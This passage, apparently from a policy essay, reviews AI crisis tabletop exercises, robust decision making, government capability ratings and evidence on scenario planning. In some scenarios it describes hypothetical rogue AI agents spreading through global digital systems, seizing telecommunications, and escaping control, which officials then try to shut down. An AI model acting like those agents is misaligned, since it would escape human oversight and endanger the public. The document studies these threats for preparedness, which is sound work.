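*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions that used the same format, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Senior officials filled every seat, with 15 to 20 in each session playing cabinet members. RAND Europe developed them with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. These sessions are better evidence of how officials would behave than the American sessions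 in which analysts played most of the roles.

In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT for large-scale cyber attacks. FlowGPT was a fictional frontier model that the players' own government had publicly backed and funded. Players spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They also lacked a baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was, so they could not decide which systems to protect first.

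The officials had no criterion for when to take emergency measures, and more data alone would not have given them one. If successful attacks rise by 10% a week, they will double in about seven weeks, but no single week will look very different from the one before. Even an official with perfect figures would still need to know what number justifies emergency measures.

The participants wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. A threshold might be a certain number of hospitals losing their computer systems. Any single measure will miss some crises, and a reluctant minister could use it as an excuse to wait. But a threshold would at least start a discussion about the response, and the European players reached that discussion late.

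A similar question arose in RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject experts. The players' advice depended partly on what should trigger escalation, how to deter others, whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or fundamentally changes them, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

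The players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. These would help the government detect an outbreak sooner, but leaders would still have to decide how much scientific and commercial progress to sacrifice for security, and when a rival's weapons programme justifies force. They would probably find these questions easier to discuss before a pandemic than during one.

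### A developer the state had paid for

The cabinets in the FlowGPT exercise had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks, so they depended on voluntary and possibly biased assessments from its developer. They lacked authority as well as information, because officials who could compel the company to open its records would not have had to rely on what it chose to share.

Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and purchasing as leverage. A government could write access to safety tests into a grant or contract before paying, while the developer still wants the money. Adding that condition would be harder once hospitals and ministries relied on the model.

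The cabinets also had political reasons not to act. Acting against FlowGPT's developer meant admitting that the government had overseen it badly, and confronting a company the state regarded as a strategic asset. None of the five kinds of decision gap covers this reluctance. Ministers may have everything they need to act and still prefer not to, so an exercise that looked only for missing powers could overlook the main obstacle.

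In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The cabinet's influence over FlowGPT's developer no longer helped much, because criminals could switch to the new model. The officials focused more on protecting likely targets, for instance by simulating attacks on critical systems. They found that specific, practical advice for the most exposed organisations was more useful than either a broad public warning or silence.

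Participants wanted help from other countries, but negotiations were too slow for the crisis. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. Wider sharing might stop more attacks, but it could also show an adversary what the government knew.

### What the Ottawa groups said

The workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 covered dangers that these crisis games mostly left out. About 30 people attended the full-day event, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They received a background paper in advance and met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

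Participants spent the day discussing scenarios in groups. The organisers had chosen the scenarios because they involved neglected risks. Participants did not have to give a president a decision within two hours. Cass-Beggs and da Mota summarise seven discussions, so some of the views may have come from only a few people.

The group discussing AI Stall concluded that wider use of existing systems could transform national security even if the technology stopped improving. Participants worried that security services might miss the change because of institutional inertia. They also feared that companies might operate above the law, and that many organisations could come to depend on the same AI system, which would give an adversary a single target.

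In the discussion of Precarious Precipice, where gradual disempowerment is a central risk, some participants foresaw a "general decline of community and democracy". They thought AI would produce or filter most of what people read, and that younger people in particular might lose touch with the world outside it. Some also expected AI to make government less transparent. Several thought government structures would need a "fundamental reimagining" rather than minor adjustments. They proposed licences for AI developers, stronger privacy rules, and housing and income support. The summary does not identify which institution should decide how much work people must keep.

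Two groups considered rival superintelligent systems. In the scenario where companies owned the systems, participants questioned whether executives would have the expertise or incentives to supervise them. Some expected governments to nationalise the companies once they understood the stakes. In the scenario where states owned the systems, participants foresaw something like a Cold War, in which a mistaken belief about who was ahead might provoke an attack. They wanted export controls and ways for rivals to share information, though badly designed controls could raise tensions.

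The two Hyperpower discussions dealt directly with tyranny. One participant suggested that a country could pretend to destroy its superintelligence under an agreement and keep using it in secret. In the Chinese version, some imagined that other countries might learn of the system only gradually, as China pulled ahead in medicine, education, technology and trade. By then it might be too late to respond. These are gaps in information, since any agreement would depend on inspectors being able to find a hidden system.

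Participants who discussed Rogue ASI expected events to move "much faster than decision makers could make decisions". They considered destroying electronics worldwide, but recognised that this would cause mass starvation and the loss of much knowledge. Some preferred to prepare offline systems and stockpiles, as governments did for nuclear war. One compared these preparations to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams. For example, a hospital that could run without the internet would also be safer in an ordinary power cut.

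At the closing session, participants proposed an office for advanced AI and asked what measurements should trigger a response. One said the riskiest scenarios were those with superintelligence in the fewest hands. This view conflicts with the expectation that governments would nationalise AI companies, since nationalisation could put several systems under one owner. Unlike players in a "Day After" exercise, the participants did not have to choose between the two.

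### Gaps that recur

Several problems came up in more than one exercise, although the stories were very different.

| Decision gap | Main kind | Where it came up |
|---|---|---|
| The government cannot judge for itself what an AI system can do | Information | Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, European sessions |
| It depends on AI companies' cooperation | Authority | Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, European sessions |
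| It has no agreed point at which to escalate | Criterion | Viral Uplift, European sessions, Ottawa workshop |
| It has no response plan ready | Means | Robot Insurgency, Ottawa workshop |
| It cannot arrange international cooperation quickly enough | Time | Robot Insurgency, European sessions |

RAND or RAND Europe ran all of these exercises except the Ottawa workshop, and used the same basic format, so some of the agreement may come from that format. Exercises by other organisations give more independent support.

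The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held a simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025. Players represented American agencies and foreign governments, including China's. They received ambiguous intelligence that a leading laboratory might have lost control of an AI system, followed by signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one attendee as saying there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events.

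The same attendee doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover them all. This is a fair objection to the many playbooks that RAND's players asked for, since a detailed plan for one crisis may not fit the next. A list of who can authorise a shutdown, and how to reach them at night, would help in many more situations than a script for one kind of attack.

Players of an older game, Intelligence Rising, ran into some of these problems before 2025. Teams act as the United States, China and large technology companies racing to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

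In those games, government policy was usually slow and reactive, with states still dealing with the effects of the last generation of AI while companies built the next. Only a few players had much influence over development, partly because frontier models need so much computing power. Cooperation usually required intervention from the top, such as nationalisation or a public-private partnership. Deception was common even when teams had an agreement. Company teams often emphasised safety to governments but gave it a low priority internally.

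These lessons come from the recollections of the three lead facilitators, and the designers had built the game around a race. The company teams acted as players expected companies to act, and real executives might behave differently. The technology in the early games is now out of date, but the officials who played the FlowGPT scenario in 2026 had the same trouble with slow cooperation and with having to rely on what a company told them.

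Some gaps appeared in only one scenario. The need for better biological surveillance came up in Viral Uplift, and the trouble with a state-funded company came up in the European sessions. Players in all four Robot Insurgency sessions wanted a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI, but those sessions all used the same scenario. In Ottawa, losing people who could do important work without AI was a particular concern only in the Precarious Precipice discussion.

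A gap that appears only once may still be important. Players are unlikely to mention disease surveillance during a robot attack, or ageing expertise during a week-long emergency. How often a gap appears therefore depends partly on how often organisers choose a scenario that could reveal it.

### Assumptions that nobody stated

In all four sessions of Robot Insurgency, once players knew that rogue agents were responsible, they recommended large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Most players seem to have missed that this plan assumed reliable communication. In only one session did anyone point out that the agents had probably taken over much of the world's telecommunications network, which would make ordinary communication unreliable.

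The other three groups' plans apparently assumed that calls and messages would still get through. They had all learned that the agents were spreading through global digital systems, but they did not account for this in their plans. The scenario exposed this assumption by requiring players to name people to contact, which raised the question of how to reach them. Organisers could test the assumption more directly by taking away the players' phones and email halfway through.

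The Ottawa workshop used two versions of Hyperpower, one with an American owner and one with a Chinese owner of the same technology, which revealed an assumption that the United States would remain Canada's ally. In the American version, some participants thought the superintelligence might solve every major problem. Others replied that many problems persist because leaders lack political will, and would remain even with good advice. In the Chinese version, some thought the superintelligence would mean the end of the world.

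The system had the same abilities in both versions, so the difference came from what participants believed about its owner. Those beliefs were partly an explicit judgement about China's record on rights, but they also depended in part on the alliance lasting.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota could report this assumption because the workshop covered both countries. A government that ran only the Chinese version could easily have concluded that its main task was to help an ally win the race. Organisers could go further by not telling some groups which country is in control, then comparing the safeguards those groups ask for with those requested by groups that know.

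### Sudden crises and slow dangers

Officials have practised less for gradual disempowerment than for the other two futures. Both it and AI-enabled tyranny came up directly in Ottawa, but only as subjects for discussion. The Brennan Center's exercises tested checks on an American president and were not about AI. In 2023, American officials rehearsed one case of disputed evidence, a fake video of a Senate candidate, which is a much smaller problem than a society that can no longer establish facts.

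Recent exercises still tend to simulate sudden attacks. In *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that members of the House of Representatives weighed responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. The news site Breaking Defense covered a US Army exercise set in 2027, in which an adversary used AI to adapt its attacks, arguably too quickly for human defenders to keep up. US Cyber Command and executives from 14 technology companies took part.

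After the Army exercise, Brandon Pugh, an official, asked whether the degree of human involvement should depend on the situation, with more risk accepted during a conflict. This matters for gradual disempowerment because armed forces that hand decisions to AI in an emergency may find it hard to take them back. Officials cannot learn whether that would happen from a game that ends with the attack.

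Corrupted information also tends to appear as a weapon within a crisis. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, describes an exercise in which the attacker moved from disrupting systems to corrupting the data behind decisions. Its targets included the software that forecast demand and scheduled cargo. The exercise tested whether officials could trust their own logistics data, but not whether the public could find out who won an election.

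The "Day After" format partly explains the imbalance. Robot Insurgency's two turns are a week apart, and RAND tells players to assume that politics and technology otherwise remain much as they are today. The short format lets RAND run many sessions, but it excludes most of the changes that make gradual disempowerment dangerous, such as the loss of skills or of public trust in every news source, because they take longer than a week.

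The roles in an exercise also affect which gaps it finds. In Robot Insurgency and the European sessions, the participants played the president's advisers or a cabinet. They could discover that the executive lacked a power it wanted, but nobody played a judge or legislator who could refuse it. Many of the remedies they asked for, such as faster procedures and the ability to shut down private machines, would strengthen the executive. A switch that could stop every networked vehicle in a city, for example, would help a government fight rogue AI but could also help it stop a protest.

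Some players in two Robot Insurgency sessions saw part of this problem when they discussed what shutdown switches would mean for civil rights. But the sessions ended before players had to decide who could stop the government from using the switches or make it give up its emergency powers. The exercises therefore don't show whether closing a decision gap in one kind of crisis would make power concentration more likely.

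In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) drew on five RAND tabletop exercises, interviews and earlier research to study what businesses and civil society could do. They suggest, for example, that employers and unions plan for workers whose jobs change, and that trusted organisations provide credible information about AI. These measures could help with slower dangers, but the study was not about whether a government would notice that people were losing influence.

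For slow dangers, there is a list of plausible worries from Ottawa but little evidence about where a government's decisions would fail. A ministry might lack the authority to limit automation, have the authority but no criterion for using it, or have both and never put the question on a minister's agenda. To find out which, officials would have to play through several years of ordinary budget and staffing decisions, with someone from outside the executive taking part.

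## From scenarios to choices between policies

Scenario exercises leave officials with a long list of things their government lacks, and few budgets would cover all of them. A ministry that needs inspectors, a second supplier, trained caseworkers and a shutdown procedure has to decide which to pay for first. Officials can use the scenarios to help them choose, by comparing how each policy would perform in each one.

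### Three uses for one set of scenarios

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises for policy teams. In backcasting, a team describes the future it wants in 2030 and works backwards to the present, listing what would have to happen at each stage. In a stress test, the team checks how one policy performs in each of the five scenarios. In a shock test, it adds an unexpected event and looks for what fails.

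Suppose a welfare ministry wants every claimant in 2030 to be able to get a decision from a person who can judge the case without AI. Its offices would have to show by 2029 that they can run for a week without the AI system. To do that, they would need enough trained caseworkers by 2028, so the ministry would have to start recruiting in 2027. By working backwards, the planning team would see that the 2030 goal depends on a hiring decision only months away. The team would then separate the steps the government controls, such as recruitment, from those it can only influence, such as the terms a foreign supplier will accept.

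Somebody also has to choose the goal, and civil servants will normally take it from ministers. That is reasonable for health or transport but riskier for power concentration, because ministers may prefer a future with fewer checks on themselves. A parliamentary committee could set its own goal and work backwards from it.

A stress test starts with a policy instead of a goal. Officials work out which features of each scenario would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to start, stop or change now to keep it working. If the same change helps in several scenarios, they have a good reason to make it first.

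Shock tests cover unexpected policy failures, trends that suddenly stop, and events that nobody foresaw. The Government Office for Science gives an example of each. Safety checks might fail because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system in every possible use. The large technology companies might lose their place at the frontier. The whole world might agree on safety standards. Even that welcome change would require a ministry to rewrite any rules it had designed for a divided world.

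### How the health department adapted the scenarios

Britain's Department of Health and Social Care, which kept only the three scenarios with the most capable AI, gave four of the other axes a meaning specific to health and care:

- access became the ability to use AI on a large scale, and the dependence on others this would create;
- security became the question of whether rules could manage the risks without making the country less competitive;
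- adoption included whether the health system would build its own expertise or become locked into one company's platform;
- global cooperation became a choice between building AI in Britain and buying it, along with Britain's influence over international standards.

The department's analysts examined all three scenarios under the same headings, which let them compare, for example, each scenario's effects on the workforce. Some headings were strategic, such as readiness and who would capture the value of AI. Others covered effects on patients, staff, equality, and the health and care systems.

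The analysts checked the scenarios by interviewing clinicians, regulators, academics, officials and people from the AI sector. Interviewees said whether the scenarios seemed credible and complete, and what opportunities and dangers they saw in each. The analysts removed names from the transcripts, sorted the comments by theme and used them to revise the scenarios.

Interviews like these can catch mistakes about how hospitals work that a general team would miss. But if a regulator finds a scenario credible, that doesn't show that any policy would succeed in it. The Government Office for Science describes the department's method but doesn't name a policy that changed as a result, so the case mainly shows how to prepare a stress test.

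### A stress test with numbers

Officials can stress-test a policy in words alone, but scores make it easier to see which disagreements matter. Suppose a benefits agency can automate its decisions with one foreign supplier (A), automate with two suppliers and keep enough staff to decide cases by hand (B), or wait (C). It scores each option on how well it would serve claimants for the money in each of three possible worlds.

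In the table, the number in brackets is the option's regret, which is how many points it scores below the best option in that world. With open competition, for example, A is best with 9 points, so B's regret is 9 − 7 = 2.

| Option | Slow AI progress | Concentrated supply | Open competition | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one foreign supplier | 6 (0) | 1 (4) | 9 (0) | 4 |
| B: two suppliers and staff | 5 (1) | 5 (0) | 7 (2) | 2 |
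| C: wait | 4 (2) | 4 (1) | 2 (7) | 7 |

Waiting scores lower than B in every world, so the agency can reject it without estimating how likely each world is. A is the best choice in two of the three worlds, but it does very badly if supply becomes concentrated and the only supplier can raise its prices or withdraw. B is best in only one world, but its score is always close to the best. Its largest regret is the smallest of the three options, which makes it the most robust by this measure.

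The agency might reach a different answer if it used probabilities. Suppose it gives slow progress a 30% chance, concentrated supply 20% and open competition 50%. The expected scores are:

- A: 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 6.5
- B: 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 7 = 6.0
- C: 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.0

Option A now ranks first. A government making hundreds of small, unrelated purchases could reasonably choose options like A, because the gains would probably outweigh the occasional bad result. An agency whose claimants could not buy food if payments stopped has more reason to choose option B.

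People who disagree about the odds can still work out which odds would change the decision. A beats B by 1 point if progress is slow and by 2 points if competition is open, but loses by 4 if supply is concentrated. Hold slow progress at 30% and let p be the chance of concentrated supply, which leaves 0.7 − p for open competition. A has the higher expected score if

0.3 × 1 + (0.7 − p) × 2 > 4p.

This simplifies to 1.7 > 6p, so A leads only while p is below about 28%.

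The agency can therefore ask forecasters only whether the chance of concentrated supply is above or below 28%. With these scores, changing the 30% for slow progress would move that threshold only between 20% and about 33%, so A always leads below that range and B always leads above it. Two experts who say 25% and 35% would choose different options, while two who say 5% and 15% would both choose A, even though their estimates differ by a factor of three.

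The scores are also judgements. If A scored 3 instead of 1 under concentrated supply, A and B would have the same largest regret. The agency could also run a shock test in which both of B's suppliers turn out to rely on the same underlying model. If this cut B's score under concentrated supply from 5 to 2, B's largest regret would still be the smallest, but waiting would become the best option in that world. The agency could then no longer rule out waiting without considering how likely each world is. Before signing, it should find out whether the suppliers are independent.

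Choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret also has known faults. RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) lists several that the statistician Leonard Savage identified. For instance, the rule can give too much weight to unlikely disasters and often fails to put the options in a simple order.

Adding an option that the rule would never select can still change how it ranks the others. In option D, the agency closes its offices and relies entirely on a competitive market, scoring 0, 0 and 12. D's largest regret is 6, so the rule would not select it. But the best score under open competition is now 12, which raises B's regret there to 5. A's largest regret stays at 4, so the rule now ranks A above B. Officials should therefore use the largest regret to find weaknesses in the options, not to choose between them automatically.

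### Robust decision making

In the 2003 report, Lempert, Popper and Steven Bankes applied similar reasoning to problems with thousands of possible futures. They consider a strategy robust if it performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures and by the standards of people with different values. They use regret to measure this, and they also search for futures in which a promising strategy fails.

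The method, called robust decision making, has four steps. Decision makers first agree on their goals, options and main uncertainties. Analysts then use a computer model to test each option under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. Next, they look for what the failures have in common. Finally, the decision makers consider whether avoiding those failures is worth changing the plan, and often repeat the steps. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, traces part of the method to Assumption-Based Planning, which RAND developed to help organisations such as the US Army find weaknesses in their plans.

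Lempert and colleagues describe how the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a Californian water agency, used the method. In 2005 the agency had made a 25-year plan that didn't consider climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated cases and counted it as failing if its total cost was at least 20% above the original estimate. It failed in about 120 of them. The plan was in serious trouble only when three things happened together: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, noticeably less of it soaked into underground reserves, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

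The agency could have made its original plan much safer just by arranging to revise it. RAND simulated a version in which managers checked the gap between supply and demand every five years and acted if it passed a set limit. This cut failures from about 120 to 30. The agency chose a version that also included more water recycling and storage, which failed in 25 cases. These results compare the plans under the model's assumptions, not in real droughts.

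In 2007 RAND used the method on a question that depended on politics. The US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, and wanted to know whether renewal would save taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 factors and found that the two that mattered most were the likelihood of a very large attack and how much a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners.

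The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing, which many people considered unrealistic. Lempert and colleagues report that almost any other assumption about those payments would have reversed the conclusion.

Analysts can bring in probabilities at the end of the process. The 2003 study used global economic development and the environment as its test case. Its most promising strategy set targets for cutting pollution but relaxed them if they cost too much. This strategy did badly in 51 of 2,278 simulated futures. The RAND team then looked at how likely those "breaking scenarios" would have to be before policymakers should choose something else, which is the same kind of question as the one behind the benefits agency's 28% threshold.

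The team also argued that including a few impossible futures does less harm than leaving out an important one. This advice is easier to follow with a computer than in a workshop, where people can discuss perhaps five scenarios in a day.

AI planners face a bigger obstacle, because robust decision making needs a model that turns assumptions into consequences. Water engineers can calculate what happens to a reservoir when rainfall drops by a tenth, but nobody has a tested model of how a faction would use AI to seize a state, or how quickly a ministry's staff would lose their skills. Running an untested model thousands of times would mostly repeat its builders' guesses. For now, robust decision making seems better suited to narrower questions, such as what a supplier's contract would cost in different markets.

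### Signposts

The water agency's revised plan relied on a signpost agreed in advance, a gap between supply and demand that would show the plan needed changing. The Government Office for Science encourages policy teams to consider what they would need to measure to know which future they were approaching.

The benefits agency could choose two signposts for concentrated supply, such as fewer than three companies bidding for its contract or its supplier raising the renewal price by more than 25%. It would commit in advance to hiring a second supplier if either happened. It could then start with one supplier, keep a small core of experienced staff and expand only if necessary.

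Suppose this adaptive option scores 5, 4 and 8 in the three worlds. Its largest regret is 1, compared with 2 for B. At the original odds, its expected score is 6.3, between B's 6.0 and A's 6.5. The agency gets most of A's benefits and avoids A's worst result.

This works only if the agency can switch in time. If bringing in a second supplier takes 18 months, a warning six months before the first one withdraws comes too late. Reviews also have to keep up with the technology. METR's figures imply that the length of software tasks AI can complete grew roughly fifteenfold per year between March 2024 and February 2026. An AI plan may be out of date within months, so the five-year review that suits a water plan could be too infrequent.

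The choice of signpost also depends on the danger. For gradual disempowerment, a ministry could use the results of its annual drill without AI. For power concentration, someone outside the executive needs to watch for early signs, such as a ministry refusing to show an auditor its AI records. By the time the executive ignores a court, the people meant to respond may already have lost the power to do so. For a degraded information ecosystem, officials could regularly survey voters face to face on whether they know when and where to vote, because online activity might not come from real people.

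### A pilot that rated government capabilities

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues tested another way to use scenarios. They looked at which response capabilities a whole government would need, rather than comparing policies for one agency. Defence planners call this approach capability-based planning. A response capability is something a government can do in a crisis, such as cutting off an AI system already in use.

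The pilot covered four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, power concentration, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI. For each class, the researchers chose three axes with two outcomes each and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For power concentration, the axes were:

- whether anyone intends the outcome;
- whether the actor is authorised to use AI for that purpose;
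- whether the AI acts by itself or a person approves the important actions.

These axes allow for cases that the British scenarios omit, such as a lawful government whose authorised AI systems make decisions on their own and concentrate power without anyone having planned it.

Four classes with eight combinations each would give 32 scenarios, but the researchers report 28 in one place and 29 in another, so they apparently left some combinations empty. When several scenarios fitted one combination, they picked the more severe. They used a grid to avoid a mistake made in the United States, where 12 of 15 official planning scenarios were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards it.

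They listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target. They rated only 13 of them, each at most twice, by working through the same questions for every scenario:

1. Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
2. Could a competent government put it together in time without having prepared?
3. Would the response fail without it?
4. How effective would it be, from 1 to 3?
5. How much harm would using it cause, from 1 to 3?

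Timing affects the answers, so the raters divided each scenario into stages. They judged a capability at the earliest stage when it was needed, the action could reach its target, and a good-faith government would know it should act and agree to do so.

That last condition is a problem for power concentration. If the government is the danger, it will not agree to act, and the capabilities that matter most may belong to courts, legislatures or the public. Raters who assume good faith could judge a power useful even though an abusive government would never use it against itself, or would use it against its opponents.

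### Coordination and its exception

Mengesha and colleagues then ranked the capabilities under five decision rules, each based on the share of scenarios in which a capability meets certain conditions.

| Decision rule | What a capability must do to count |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Help at least partly, without causing severe harm |
| Decisive-only | Change the course of the crisis, without causing severe harm |
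| Do-no-harm | Help at least partly, at no cost beyond money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Help at least partly, and have no substitute |
| Worst-case | Meet the load-bearing conditions in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence |

("No-regret" here means useful and not too harmful. It is not the regret calculated for the benefits agency.)

Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under most rules. If that result holds, a government could start coordinating before ministers agree on how much risk to accept. The researchers suggest two cheap first steps: naming a lead institution for each type of crisis, and checking which AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators would take part in a response.

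The exception was the decisive-only rule. Mobilising institutions met it in 4% of the 28 scenarios (about one), while cutting off systems already in use met it in 32% (about nine), the highest share. Coordination seems to help in most crises but rarely to end them. A government that invested only in coordination might quickly bring the right people together but still be unable to stop the system.

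Coordination may also rank high partly because it is so broad. Mobilising institutions would probably help at least a little in any national crisis, whereas cutting off computing power helps only in particular cases. A rule that counts the scenarios in which a capability helps will tend to favour broader capabilities.

The raters also thought that a government would usually have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities before a crisis. The gap between needing a capability and being able to improvise it was 62% for loss of control and 57% for power concentration, but 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats, where existing institutions could do more. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so lacking any one of them could make the response fail.

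In one power concentration scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", none of the 13 rated capabilities was indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that either their scenario set has a gap or the problem falls outside emergency response. An indispensable capability could also be among the 52 they did not rate. But the result fits the Canadian Hyperpower scenario, whose lessons mostly concern prevention.

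### What the pilot can and cannot guide

Mengesha and colleagues treat their rankings as tentative and call the numbers illustrative. The raters belonged to the team that built the scenarios, and most of these capabilities haven't been tried in a real AI crisis. Rating all 65 against 28 scenarios would require each rater to make up to five judgements on each of 1,820 pairs, or as many as 9,100 in total. The researchers tried using AI models to help, but say that experts would have to check the models' ratings before anyone relied on them.

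The method also does not determine how much to spend or when. A capability that helps in 20 scenarios might cost a hundred times as much as one that helps in 15. Because the ratings are based on a generally competent government, each country would still have to find out what its own government can do.

The choice of dangers is a more basic limit. Where possible, the researchers picked scenarios with clear triggers or tangible harms, because these make it easier to say when a crisis begins. This works for a cyber attack, but with gradual disempowerment a rater would struggle to identify the stage at which the government should act. None of the four classes is about a degraded information ecosystem either.

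A finance ministry that set its budget from these ratings would therefore tend to underfund protection against slow dangers. It could close some of that gap by running stress tests like the benefits agency's over ten or fifteen years instead of four. The scores would have to include whether people could still take the work back at the end.

### Where the work could sit

The Cabinet Office's National Capabilities Assessment compares the British government's preparedness for emergencies with a set of reasonable worst cases. The 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities and was the first to include a dedicated red team to challenge the findings. The Government Office for Science supported it. Mengesha and colleagues consider the assessment Britain's only existing way to prepare for sudden AI crises.

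The assessment of Britain's readiness could miss the worst AI cases. British officials class AI as a chronic risk, and the Cabinet Office's 2025 Resilience Action Plan says the government generally handles chronic risks by changing policy and strategy instead of through emergency response. Unless someone adds AI scenarios, the assessment could show that Britain is ready for a power cut without testing whether anyone could shut down a runaway AI system. The Cabinet Office has an opportunity to add them during its current review of how it assesses national risks, which covers whether to consider several scenarios. It plans to apply the lessons from 2027.

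It is not clear who would do this. Mengesha and colleagues found no British body responsible for working out which AI capabilities the government needs across departments, and they did not propose one. Normally, the department that handles a subject day to day also leads the response to emergencies in that area. But when officials do not yet know who or what caused an AI crisis, they may be unable to tell which department should lead.

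After the pandemic, Britain changed how it handles crises that affect many departments. Roger Hargreaves, a Cabinet Office director, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in July 2026 that his department now shares ownership of such risks with the lead department (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). The UK government (2025) says its internal plans for each catastrophic risk set out who does what. The same arrangement could work for AI, with the Cabinet Office keeping the scenarios and ratings and each department maintaining its own capabilities.

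At the same hearing, the security minister, Angela Eagle, argued against a separate emergency organisation because it would lack specialist knowledge. Lord Oates suggested that other sectors might learn from finance, where firms have to test themselves against serious risks and a regulator evaluates the results. Eagle preferred a voluntary approach for now. The government could still require such tests in its own contracts, for instance by making an AI supplier show how customers would cope if it had to withdraw its model.

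The Cabinet Office should not be the only owner of the work on power concentration, because it works for the prime minister and the National Capabilities Assessment is internal. The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended an independent statutory body to assess preparedness for the largest emergencies. The government instead chose panels of outside experts, which can scrutinise its plans and make recommendations but leave the decisions to ministers. Parliament could commission its own version of the ratings. Mengesha and colleagues took all their scenarios from published sources, so a committee could start with the same set without seeing secret material. The committee would need to drop the assumption of good faith and find out which capabilities would still work if the prime minister refused to use them.

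## Whether scenario exercises improve decisions

Saying that a scenario exercise works could mean four things. The exercise might change what participants believe. It might improve their judgement, so that they estimate more accurately or choose more consistently. It might lead a government to do something it would not otherwise have done. And that action might leave people better off.

Any of these can happen without the next. Officials at the welfare ministry could leave an exercise worried about a reliable supplier. They could be right to worry but not get the money for a second supplier. Or they could hire a second supplier that fails in the same week as the first.

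There is fairly good evidence that scenario exercises change beliefs, mixed evidence on whether they improve judgement, little evidence on whether they affect government action, and almost none on whether they improve outcomes. Frith and Tapinos (2020) argue in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis* that most writers on scenario planning explain how to use it and assert that it works, but rarely test its recommended features robustly.

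### Changing what people believe

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) is the best study of working experts. The study used three one-day workshops at American transport agencies that were planning roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. Participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners.

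In the first two workshops, each expert said beforehand whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers then assigned the experts to scenarios at random, balancing the groups by type of employer. Each group spent the morning on its scenario, then answered the same questions again. In the afternoon, the experts heard what the other groups had concluded and answered a third time.

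At one workshop at an ocean port, experts had changed 288 of their 404 judgements about investments (71%) by the end of the morning, and the changes tended to follow the scenario. Of all changed judgements, 47% became more favourable and 53% less favourable. When the expert's group had found the investment useful in its scenario, 63% became more favourable, and when the group had found it wasteful, 69% became less favourable. Experts who had started out certain changed only 37% of their judgements.

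The exercise changed the experts' judgments but did not clearly improve them. The agency wanted advice that would hold up whatever the next 30 years brought, but the experts' judgments shifted towards the one future they happened to draw. A different draw might have shifted them the other way. Each group's verdict also included each expert's own vote, so some of the agreement between the experts and their group is unsurprising.

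The third workshop is more encouraging, because its participants moved towards flexible plans, which suit an uncertain future. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose between four ways of investing, which ranged in flexibility from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for a type of infrastructure. After they had considered several scenarios, the share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, and the share for the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%. But the questionnaire pointed out which options were flexible, and after a day of contrasting futures the experts could probably guess which answer the organisers wanted.

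None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. People often answer a question differently the second time, especially on a seven-level confidence scale, so some of the 71% would have changed their answers without the workshop.

Planners also hope that scenarios will reduce overconfidence, but the results conflict. In a 1993 experiment that Phadnis and colleagues describe, Paul Schoemaker had MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins, with a range around each figure. The ranges widened after the students worked with scenarios, which suggests they became less sure. This experiment had no control group either. According to a note in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning*, Schoemaker also found that ranges could shrink when people had to give reasons for extreme outcomes, because they did not believe their own reasons.

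Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, did use a control group and found the opposite. Their 186 participants read one scenario, two or none, then made forecasts for the next fifty years of things such as the murder rate in Chicago. Reading any scenario made people more confident, and reading two did not undo the effect. At the port, average confidence barely changed by the end of the day, from 81.1% to 81.4%, so a ministry cannot count on an exercise to make its officials less confident.

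### Improving judgement

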